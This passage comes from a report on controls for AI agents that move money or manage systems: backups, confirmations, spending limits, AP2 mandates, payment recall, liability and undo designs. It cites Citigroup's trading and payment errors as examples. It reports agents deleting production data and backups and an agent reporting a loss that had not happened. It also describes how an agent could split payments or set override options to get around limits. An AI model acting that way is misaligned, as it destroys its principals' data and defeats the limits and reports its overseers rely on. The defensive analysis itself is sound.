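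A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect data lost inside a volume. docrocket-mad describes in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* how a database command that removes a whole group of tables deleted a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. The person who replied on the forum called this a very different scenario from PocketOS, where the agent deleted the volume itself. The delay wouldn't have protected the database that LiteLLM overwrote either, because nobody sent a delete request. Databases can undo a group of changes through transactions, but only until the program confirms them. Prisma has gone further and removed the reset command from version 8 of its tools.

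### Backups the agent can't reach

Crane describes a backup on the same volume as "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". In August 2026, Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. To protect against this, it recommended logical dumps, which are exported copies of a database's contents that a customer can store elsewhere.

Storing backups elsewhere helps only if the agent's credentials don't work there. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, reported in March 2026 that Claude Code had deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community, and their backups while moving a server. One solution is a storage account that lets the agent or the server add backups but not change or remove old ones.

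Keeping a backup with a second company is safer still. In 2024, Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian investment fund, though no AI agent was involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that the fund's copies in another Google region didn't protect it, but a backup with a different provider did. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. Customers with no copy outside Railway could have been unable to use their backups that day, even if the backups were intact.

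When a database is deleted, a company loses the records it added since its last independent copy. If it makes one every night, a deletion at a random time destroys 12 hours of records on average and 24 at most. With nightly copies, PocketOS would have had to rebuild Friday's bookings instead of three months' worth.

The company also has to test now and then that it can restore the copy. The most widely confirmed loss of autumn 2026 was a season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report by the newspaper Aftonbladet. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished season weeks before the premiere on 22 November. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that it had postponed the show until next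 year and that the season needed recutting from the raw footage. But its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error.

Landymore points out that Lindqvist's statement doesn't rule out AI playing some part, and the cause remains disputed. Lindqvist did say that the deletion led to a delay of months because the backup didn't work. Mastiff could have discovered this beforehand by restoring a single episode.

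### Asking a person first

Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. But an agent can look up the name and type it, and an agent that manages the mailbox, as many office agents do, can approve the request by email. A text message to a phone that the agent can't access is much safer.

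The message also has to correct the false assumption. A developer who thinks the agent is working in staging may well agree to "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" but would find it hard to misunderstand "This volume holds PocketOS's live database, which received a booking one minute ago." Railway's software should take these facts from its own servers rather than from the agent, which would have described the volume as staging.

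Railway's own agent lists destructive changes for the user to approve or discard, and none takes effect without approval. In May 2026 this seems to have saved a customer's database. danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, complained that the agent had erased a volume it had flagged as corrupted, and had then advised restoring a backup the customer didn't have. Railway replied that neither the removal of the old volume nor the creation of the new one had taken effect, because the customer's screenshots showed both as "Discarded". As in Lemkin's case, the agent had reported a loss that hadn't happened.

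Asking people to confirm actions is least effective when they have to do it all day. People can click through even a serious warning, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022. Companies rarely need to delete a production database, so they can tolerate a slow process for it, such as requiring approval from two people.

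## Citigroup's 2022 order: limits on the size of an action

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and created an order to sell $444 billion. No AI agent was involved, but the case is useful because two UK regulators investigated it and published how high each limit was, what it stopped and what it let through, which is more than companies usually reveal about their agents.

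Citigroup's controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. The bank still sold roughly $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, lost $48 million, and paid £61.6 million in fines.

### A sum of money in the quantity field

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms behave, describes the order almost minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024). A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, a trade that would cost Citigroup money if share prices fell. To offset part of that risk, the trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares.

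The order-entry program had two fields for the size of a sale, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the second. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to

58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion,

close to the FCA's figure of $444 billion. This unit error multiplied the amount by about 7,700.

The trader did check the total. A field on the screen normally showed the units multiplied by the previous day's closing price, but the data feed was down and the program used −1 as the price, so the field read −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one. A blank field would have been safer, because the trader would probably have looked elsewhere.

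### 711 warnings in one box

The program split the sale into 349 orders, one for each company's shares, and applied five limits to them. The trader could dismiss the soft limits but not the hard ones.

| What the program limited | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | $2 billion | Hard |
| Number of shares in one order | 200 million | Hard |
| Value of all the orders together | $100 million | Soft |
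| Value of one order | $50 million | Soft |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | Soft |

The orders set off 711 warnings, listed in a single box that showed 18 lines at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings came from hard limits. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The most useful warning, about the combined value, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the data feed was down. A second box then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

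Citigroup had reason to expect this. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader explained that the warning box came up often because of problems with market data and price limits. People get used to closing a warning that often appears for harmless reasons. The bank's own auditors also reported that year that managers in the region weren't monitoring how traders overrode soft limits.

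The thresholds for these warnings were reasonable. The sale the trader intended would have averaged $166,000 per order, far below the $50 million soft limit, so hundreds of size warnings clearly indicated a mistake. The program could have shown the largest breach first or made the trader type in the total value before continuing.

An agent can dismiss warnings too. If a payment tool lets the agent set an "override" option in its request, the agent can bypass every limit the option covers, and it has a reason to do so when a limit stops it from finishing its task. Only a person or a separate system should be able to override these limits.

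### Where the $444 billion went

The table follows the 349 orders through Citigroup's systems.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits in the order-entry program stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

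The hard limit of $2 billion was too high for this kind of trade, at about 12,000 times the average order the trader intended. The mistaken orders averaged $1.27 billion, 7,700 times the intended average, so only the largest ones exceeded the limit.

The program also removed the 58 largest orders and sent on the other 291. When one order in six breaks a limit that nobody may override, the rest probably contain the same mistake. The same failure could occur when an agent pays a batch of invoices, so the payment software should hold the whole batch if several payments are too large.

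A hard limit on the combined value would have stopped everything. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a $4 billion limit since May 2013, but the bank had not introduced one in London. Both regulators call such a limit the primary control against this kind of mistake. Citigroup gave the London desk the same limit 11 days after the incident and also reduced the hard limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million.

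After the orders left the order-entry program, the trading system sold the shares slowly because the trader had chosen a method that splits each order into small pieces and sells them over the day, to avoid moving the price. That method, together with the suspensions, kept sales to about $1.4 billion in 14 minutes, though an index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader checked a separate risk system, expecting it to show that Citigroup would gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares. It showed instead that the bank would lose from rising prices on $800 million of shares, and that figure was growing quickly. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10.

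The staff responsible for monitoring didn't catch the error. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about large orders, but the staff who normally read them were on leave. The desk covering for them didn't escalate the alerts. Its staff were calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, then waited four hours before following up.

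The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered four years of weak controls, including the May 2022 order. *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures*, from Daily Sabah, puts the total at $78.5 million, well above the trading loss.

### Limits per action, over time and relative to something else

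A limit on each action is the easiest kind to build, but it has to allow the largest genuine action. The client trade behind this sale was worth about $1.1 billion, so a limit of $4 billion for the whole desk is reasonable. But that limit is 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so a mistake that multiplied the sale by 50 would still pass. An agent that pays both rent and stationery bills has the same problem unless each kind of payment has its own limit.

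A limit over time caps the total amount, or the number of actions, in an hour, a day or a month. It catches repeated and split payments that a limit per action misses. However, one large mistake can use up the allowance and block genuine payments for the rest of the period, though people will notice the disruption.

Relative limits compare an action with something else, such as the usual payment to the same supplier. The London desk had a soft limit based on each stock's average daily trading volume, but no hard limit for orders that went through Citigroup's trading algorithms. Orders that went straight to an exchange had a hard limit of 95% of average daily volume. According to the FCA, that limit would have cancelled every order in this sale. It would also have worked without the price feed, because it compares the number of shares in an order with the average number traded per day.

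A limit based on past behaviour doesn't work for a new supplier, which has no history. It can also drift upwards if the agent's overpayments become part of the history. Using the median of past payments makes this less likely, because one wrong payment of $100,000 barely changes the median.

As in the Lobstar Wilde case, comparing the action with its purpose is often better. The trader was selling shares to offset a $1.1 billion position, so a sale about 400 times that size couldn't have been right. For supplier payments, the equivalent rule is that total payments against an invoice can't exceed the invoice amount shown in an independent record.

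### What US law requires of brokers

US law requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or let customers trade through them, to set limits of this kind. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the requirement, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The brokers' controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or appear to be mistakes, according to the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010).

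The thresholds apply to each customer's orders in total, so a customer can't get around them by placing many small orders. According to CertFuel's *Market Access Rule*, a study guide for brokerage exams, the checks for mistakes cover price, size and apparent duplicates, and must be automatic for electronic orders. Surveillance staff must get reports of completed trades immediately. The firm must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

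The broker must also have "direct and exclusive" control of these limits, according to the SEC's release. This would be a good rule for companies with agents, even though Rule 15c3-5 doesn't cover ordinary bill payments. The company should keep the agent's limits in its own payment software or at its bank, where the agent can't change them, because a limit in the agent's instructions doesn't meet that standard.

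SEC staff leave the level of the thresholds to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to another summary on Mondaq.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more mistakes but holds up more genuine payments. As in malha's scoring, the aim is to limit the combined harm from needless checks and missed mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 5,000 payments a month, usually of $1,000. Staff check any payment above a chosen multiple of the supplier's usual amount, and each check costs $15 of their time. The agent pays one invoice a month at three times its amount, one every two months at ten times, and one every ten months at 100 times. The company recovers none of the excess. These figures are invented, as are the numbers of genuine payments held for checking.

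| Staff check payments above | Genuine payments held | Cost of checks | Expected loss from missed mistakes | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the usual amount | 150 | $2,250 | $0 | $2,250 |
| 5 times | 20 | $300 | $2,000 | $2,300 |
| 20 times | 1 | $15 | $6,500 | $6,515 |
| No limit | 0 | $0 | $16,400 | $16,400 |

The first two thresholds cost almost the same only if staff catch every mistake in the payments they check. With the lowest threshold, they see about 94 genuine payments for each mistake. If they got used to approving payments and let through one mistake in ten, the expected loss would be $1,640 and the total cost $3,890. The threshold of five times would then be cheaper, as long as staff checked its much shorter list carefully.

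A company also has to review its thresholds. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised this threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the May 2022 incident. On the day of the incident, the system suspended only eight orders. The FCA concludes that with the old threshold, the system would have suspended more orders and Citigroup would have sold less.

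This mistake is common enough that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warns about it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failures the regulator has found, including thresholds that don't suit the firm's business and a lack of procedures for reversing temporary changes. An expiry date on every temporary change would solve the second problem.

A threshold isn't a hard limit if the person or agent it restricts can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in their quoting system about 985 times without the approval that the bank required. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, and the traders didn't know that they needed approval. An AI agent with access to the payment software's settings could also change its own limit.

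### Signed limits for purchases by agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is intended to attach a user's limits to each purchase so that shops and payment companies can check them. It is a set of rules for how different companies' software communicates, and it doesn't move money itself. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised, each with a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes the record.

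In an example from AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and the documentation around it, an agent buys a pair of limited-edition shoes while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One names the shoes and the shop, and the other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop.
2. The user reads and approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. In the example, the mandates expire after an hour.
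3. The agent finds the shoes for $199. The shop signs the details of the order, and the agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase.
4. The company that holds the user's card details compares the payment with the open mandate before it releases anything the agent can pay with.
5. The shop compares the order with the other open mandate, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.

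The specification requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even if a company uses a language model for other parts of the job, so the agent can't get past them by arguing. If every company follows the specification, the agent can't exceed the user's limits.

A payment mandate can set a minimum and maximum amount, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and the first and last dates for payment. It can also list the permitted payees and payment methods. For a budget *B*, the check is

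new payment + all earlier payments under the mandate ≤ *B*.

The checker therefore has to keep a running total, which is harder than checking one payment, and some software doesn't do it yet. Farigate, whose product checks mandates, says in its documentation that the product records budgets and limits on repeat payments but doesn't yet enforce them. With such a checker, an agent with a limit of $200 per payment and a budget of $1,000 could exceed the budget by making six payments of $200.

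AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example gives 100.50, which is presumably meant as dollars. It gives no unit for the budget, and the example is 1000.00. If one company's software writes a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and another's reads the figure as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. The error in this report's opening invoice example could therefore occur in the limit as well as the payment. Stating the unit inside every amount field would prevent it.

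### Version 0.2 and the card networks

Google has released version 0.2 of AP2, which adds support for payments made while the user is absent, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. Eco, a payment software company, dates version 0.2 to April 2026, and it was still current in late August. Use seems limited. Lumar, which rates websites' readiness for agents, found early pilots in July 2026 but no verified use in live business by an outside company.

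The card networks are working on related standards. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorised. EMVCo, the standards body that the big card networks own, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what a consumer allowed an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). A third project aims to make the different protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

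All of this mainly serves to share proof of what the user wanted. A company that needs a spending cap now can give its agent a separate virtual card with a low limit. Card issuers offered these cards long before AI agents existed, and the issuer enforces the limit whether or not the shop supports AP2.

### Does a signed record prevent an unwanted purchase?

The main objection to these protocols is that good records can document an unwanted purchase without stopping it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Every record is accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

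The purchase goes through because the user gave the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier, and the shop can't see today's instruction. Luitel proposes a signed version of the task's limits, which the shop checks before it takes the order.

AP2 already works much like this. Without a suitable mandate, a shop that follows it must not complete an order, and the company with the card details must not release them. In the shirt example, the user never approved a purchase, so there would be no mandate and the order would fail. The objection is therefore too strong for purchases through AP2.

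Mandates protect a user only if the agent has no other means of paying. An agent that is logged in to an ordinary shop with a saved card can pay without a mandate. This resembles the PocketOS case, in which the agent used a token that somebody had created for another purpose.

The mandate can also be wrong, because the agent drafts it. If the agent turns $30 into $300, the user has to notice the error before approving the mandate. People can approve a wrong amount even when it is displayed, as Citigroup's trader did by clicking OK on a box that showed $196 billion.

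A purchase within the limits can still be unwanted. As PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out, someone who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms the agent accepted and stops riskier choices until a person approves them. In AP2, a shop that is unsure what the user wants can send the order back for the user to approve directly, but AP2 doesn't require this for purchases such as non-refundable tickets.

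BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a competing proposal, also objects that users can't quickly withdraw an agent's authority under AP2. Its comparison uses terms from AP2's first version. The current version recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which helps, but an agent can still spend a lot in an hour. AP2 also doesn't specify who bears the loss in a dispute or how long each company must keep its records.

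### What size limits miss

Limits on the size of an action do little to stop small, repeated mistakes. An agent that always misses a 2% early-payment discount overpays by $20 on a $1,000 invoice. On $2 million of invoices a month, that adds up to $40,000, but no single payment looks unusual and the monthly total is only slightly high.

Software can also repeat an action very quickly. In May 2021, Citigroup's software began sending near-identical pieces of one client order to an exchange, at about 600 per second. The exchange noticed, but by the time Citigroup's staff stopped the software, it had generated 1,066,493 of them, which would take about half an hour at that rate. Citigroup had a control against duplicate orders, but a software bug had switched it off four months earlier, along with checks on price and volume. The same control generated the alerts for monitoring staff, so they received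 none. A company should therefore check that its limits work by regularly sending a request that they ought to block.

Splitting a large action into smaller ones gets around a limit on the size of each action, even when nobody intends harm. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup order for 3,516,027 shares because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million. Staff split it into two smaller orders and resubmitted them, but only the first arrived before the market closed. The matching order to sell never went through because nobody had noticed that the exchange had rejected it too. Buying without the matching sale pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The bank later changed its software to avoid such rejections.

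An agent might also split a payment to get under a limit. If a $10,000 limit blocks its $12,000 payment, sending two payments of $6,000 is an obvious way around it, and suppliers often accept part-payments. A daily limit per supplier would catch this. It would also help if the rejection message directed the agent to a person who can approve the payment, because an agent told only that the amount is too large has a reason to try a smaller one.

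Finally, a payment of the usual size can go to the wrong supplier. A list of approved payees prevents this only if the wrong supplier isn't on it. AP2 requires a unique identifier for each shop, although the short examples in its documentation give only a name and a website. It also ties each payment to an order signed by the shop, so the agent can't use the payment for a different order. For invoices, a company can similarly compare the bank account in each payment with the one in the supplier's contract. If it finds the mistake only after paying, it has to ask for the money back, as Citigroup has had to do more than once.

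## Reversing a wrong payment: two Citigroup cases and software that can undo

In April 2024, Citigroup staff credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, but the money never left the bank, which reversed the entry within hours at no loss. In August 2020, staff mistakenly sent about $894 million to companies that had lent money to the cosmetics firm Revlon, and the bank spent two years in court over more than half of it.

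### The $81 trillion entry

*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) relays a Financial Times report based on internal documents. Two employees let the wrong amount through, and a third noticed it 90 minutes after it was posted. Citigroup told Lake that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts. The bank therefore needed only an opposite entry to correct it, and nobody outside the bank had to agree.

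Citigroup also said that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. That is easy to believe for a sum more than 500 times the bank's market value, but less reassuring for a $28,000 entry, which any bank could pay. The same internal documents list ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023.

### The Revlon payment

Citigroup administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it was supposed to pass on $7.8 million in interest. It also sent out the principal, according to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), an opinion of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

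The easiest way to make this payment in Citigroup's loan software was to enter the whole loan as paid off and direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank. By default, the software sent everything out by wire. According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields to override this, but the employee filled in only one. A colleague and a senior manager checked the transaction and approved it because they also believed that one field was enough.

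The software warned that funds would leave the bank but gave no amount. The colleague wanted the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". He then told the team by email that the principal had gone to the wash account. This was a silent failure much like an agent's false report of success. The screenshots already in the file showed the error, listing $894 million under "Amount Paid".

A simple comparison of the outgoing payment with the money Revlon had sent would have caught the error. Revlon had sent Citigroup only enough for the interest, and the bank was about to pay out roughly 116 times that amount.

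Citigroup staff found the error during reconciliation at about nine the next morning. They first suspected a software fault, and the first recall notices went out at 14:25. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to refuse, because Revlon was close to bankruptcy and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Returning the cash would have left them with debt worth $100–150 million.

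New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment, but a creditor can keep one that pays what a debtor owes if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it. According to Choate (2022), a law firm, a district court accepted that defence in February 2021. The Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't due for another three years. Court orders had kept the lenders from moving the disputed money in the meantime, so it was still there to recover.

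The exception matters to any company whose agent pays bills. If an agent pays an invoice twice, the supplier has no claim to the second payment. But if the agent pays a bill that is due when the company meant to withhold payment, perhaps because the goods were faulty, a supplier who doesn't know about the mistake may have a good argument for keeping the money. This kind of mistake is also harder to notice, because the payment looks correct.

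### How far each kind of payment can be recalled

The table compares the main types of payment under US rules. The Automated Clearing House (ACH) network carries most American wages and many supplier payments.

| Type of payment | How the sender can get it back | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry between a bank's own accounts | An opposite entry | Nobody notices the error |
| Card | A refund from the merchant, or a dispute through the card issuer | The dispute needs a recognised ground |
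| ACH | A reversal within five banking days, for a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient | The recipient has emptied the account |
| Wire | Cancellation before the bank acts on the order, and afterwards only a request | The recipient refuses |
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient sends it back | The recipient refuses, and usually no bank or issuer can step in |

The five-day period for ACH makes the timing of reconciliation important. A month has about 21 banking days. A company that reconciles only at the end of the month can still reverse errors from roughly the last five of them, or

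5 / 21 ≈ 24%

if errors are spread evenly. A company that reconciles every day can attempt a reversal for all the errors it finds.

Wires are riskier, because Citigroup's check the next morning was too late to cancel one. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes. An agent that can choose how to pay should therefore use the payment method that is easiest to recall, unless the payment is urgent.

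### Who pays when an agent made the mistake

AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, so courts have to hold a user, developer or operator responsible for an agent's errors, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

Banks have started to specify in their terms who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake, and it is mostly the customer. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced new terms for outside AI tools from 24 November 2026. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, the bank treats any transaction an agent makes with the customer's login or permission as the customer's own. The customer bears the loss even if the agent misread the instruction or exceeded its limits, unless a consumer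 protection law requires otherwise. The bank also accepts no duty to check whether the agent's instructions are valid.

Citibank changed its terms similarly. JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that log in with customers' passwords, and Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* allows agents only through approved connections, but there are none so far. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether big banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, thinks AI developers should bear the responsibility.

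The legal exception for consumers may not help much. Under Regulation E, a federal rule, a bank can be liable for an "error", which includes unauthorised and incorrect transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, asks whether a consumer has authorised a transfer that an agent makes. If I lend somebody my card, the law generally treats what they buy as authorised until I tell the bank to stop. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns in a letter that the usual cap on a consumer's losses may not apply to transfers made by agents. "Incorrect" probably covers a transfer in which the bank sends a different sum from the one ordered. If an agent orders a $1,000 payment for a $100 bill, a bank that sends $1,000 has done what it was told.

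Regulation E covers only consumer accounts, so a business has to rely on its contracts and on general commercial law.

Card disputes were designed for merchant errors and fraud. An American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that cases where only the agent has made a mistake are "a new paradigm", and that the company would back both the customer and the merchant. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, names American Express as the only card provider that offers such protection. But American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as something for "the future", and limits it to registered agents that send the company proof of what the customer wanted. Customers should check whether the protection has started before relying on it.

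A buyer can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies the standard American test to AI agents. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the deal and materially hurt the buyer, and the buyer must not have accepted the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A supplier who gets an order for 10,000 desks from a firm with 20 employees has reason to suspect an error. If the firm orders 25 desks instead of 20, the supplier has no such reason, and the firm probably has to pay.

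Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it on a bet with borrowed money. The researchers he covers argue that nobody now has to repay the customer. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect the courts to deal with such cases. Until then, the most useful precaution may be Kiplinger's recommendation to give the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss whoever is liable.

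### An order, a payment and an email

Software can make some actions easier to undo, or hold them until someone can check them. Suppose a customer orders 40 chairs from a furniture dealer. The dealer's agent has to order them from a supplier at $150 each, pay the supplier $6,000, and email the customer a delivery date. It misreads 40 as 400, so the supplier's bill comes to $60,000.

**A trial run** shows what a request would do without carrying it out. Here it would list an order for 400 chairs, a payment of $60,000 and one email. A rule that compares the order with the customer's original request would then stop the agent. Without that comparison, the trial run only shows the wrong number in advance. In the Revlon case, a trial run showing $902 million leaving the bank would have given the three people an amount they could recognise as wrong.

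**A hold** delays an action after the software has accepted it. The dealer's software might hold the email for an hour and the payment until the evening, and the dealer could cancel either in that time without consequence. A hold is especially valuable for the email, because once it has gone, the dealer can only send a correction, which the customer may read only after hiring people to unload 400 chairs.

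**An all-or-nothing transaction** groups several changes so that all of them take effect or none does. The dealer's database can record the order, the expected delivery and the debt to the supplier this way. If the third change fails, the database undoes the other two. But the transaction usually can't include changes in the supplier's or the bank's system.

**A saga** handles steps that cross those boundaries. Database researchers proposed it in 1987. It breaks a long job into smaller steps and pairs each step with a compensating action:

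1. Order the chairs. To compensate, cancel the order.
2. Pay the supplier. To compensate, request a refund.
3. Email the customer. No action can compensate fully.

If the payment fails, the software cancels the order and does not send the email. If a later step fails beyond repair, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order, so it requests the refund before it cancels the order. The email comes last because it is the hardest step to undo. If only the email fails, the software should try sending it again, since the order itself is still valid and does not need to be cancelled.

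*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permission and can itself fail. For example, an agent may be allowed to pay suppliers but not to request refunds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes that permission for an action include permission to compensate for it.

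A saga has a more serious weakness when the failure is silent. It starts undoing things only when a step reports a failure, and in this example no step does. The supplier accepts the order for 400 chairs, the bank sends $60,000 and the email arrives, so the saga finishes successfully. Somebody still has to find the error and start the compensation. If the supplier takes back the 360 extra chairs for a 10% fee, the mistake costs

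360 × $150 × 0.10 = $5,400.

The same mistake would have cost nothing if a check had found it during the hold.

### Keys that prevent a second payment

*Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes that an error message doesn't prove that a payment failed, so a retry after a dropped connection can pay the right amount twice.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that marks two requests as the same payment:

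1. Before paying, the dealer's software creates a key and saves it.
2. It sends the key with the request, and the payment company stores the key with the result.
3. If no answer arrives, the software sends the same request with the same key.
4. The payment company finds the key and returns the first result without paying again.

The key has to survive a crash, so the software should save it outside the agent's conversation. It should be built from facts that don't change, such as the supplier's number, the invoice number and the instalment, because an agent that generates a new key for each attempt has no protection against paying twice. The protection also depends on the bank storing the key. If the bank doesn't, the software has to look up the first payment before trying again. Stripe stores keys but may delete them after 24 hours, so a retry two days later also needs that lookup.

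### Research on undo for agents

GoEX, a 2024 design from the University of California, Berkeley, set out much of the idea. Its developers argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to review the action beforehand. They proposed letting a model act, showing a person the result, and undoing the action if the person objected. If an action couldn't be undone, they wanted to limit the possible damage in advance.

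STRATUS (2025) applied undo to agents that repair cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS saves a checkpoint, tries a repair and then measures how severe the fault is. If the repair has made things worse, a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of the actions, reverses them. STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems.

That result is encouraging for cloud repair, but it may not carry over to accounts. When a cloud service gets worse, it produces more errors or responds more slowly, and the system can use these signs to trigger an undo. A payment to the wrong supplier causes neither, so an accounts department would need a substitute, such as a control total or a match with the invoice.

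*Cordon* (2026) keeps an agent's changes in a staging area, where the software can accept or abandon them together. In 15 trials with scripted failures, abandoning the changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. In tests with a real model, model calls fell from 162 to between 119 and 127, and the model processed 23.6–28.4% less text, probably because the agent had less cleaning up to do. However, the rollback test checked for differences in files, which are among the easiest things to restore, while a refund can take days however fast the software is.

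Other systems focus on actions outside the computer. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery*, Atomix reverses external effects where it can and holds back the irreversible ones. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions while planning the job. This is flexible, but the model could put the same wrong amount into the payment and the refund. *POLAR* scores how reversible an action is before the agent takes it, which could help a company decide which actions to hold.

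There is little evidence on how well any of this works with money. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which adds compensating actions to agents' tools, couldn't use one existing benchmark to study side effects because the benchmark's tasks only read data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. That low share is less surprising than it looks because many of the works deal with memory rather than payments. But the survey found no work that tested whether an agent can reverse an outside action after its permission has expired, which is common when someone discovers an error weeks later.

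### When undo comes too late

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more other people and programs act on it. In the Revlon case, one manager had already told a custodian to record the money as a repayment of the loan. In the dealer's company, a second agent might see 400 chairs on order and cancel a purchase of a similar model, which cancelling the order for the 400 chairs would not restore. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that compensation is harder when several agents work at the same time, because undoing one agent's actions may require changes to another's.

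To limit this, *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If a company learns that its agent has misread a currency rule for three weeks, it can then list every payment that relied on the rule. Without those links, someone has to search all the agent's payments, and the time for reversing the earliest ones runs out during the search.

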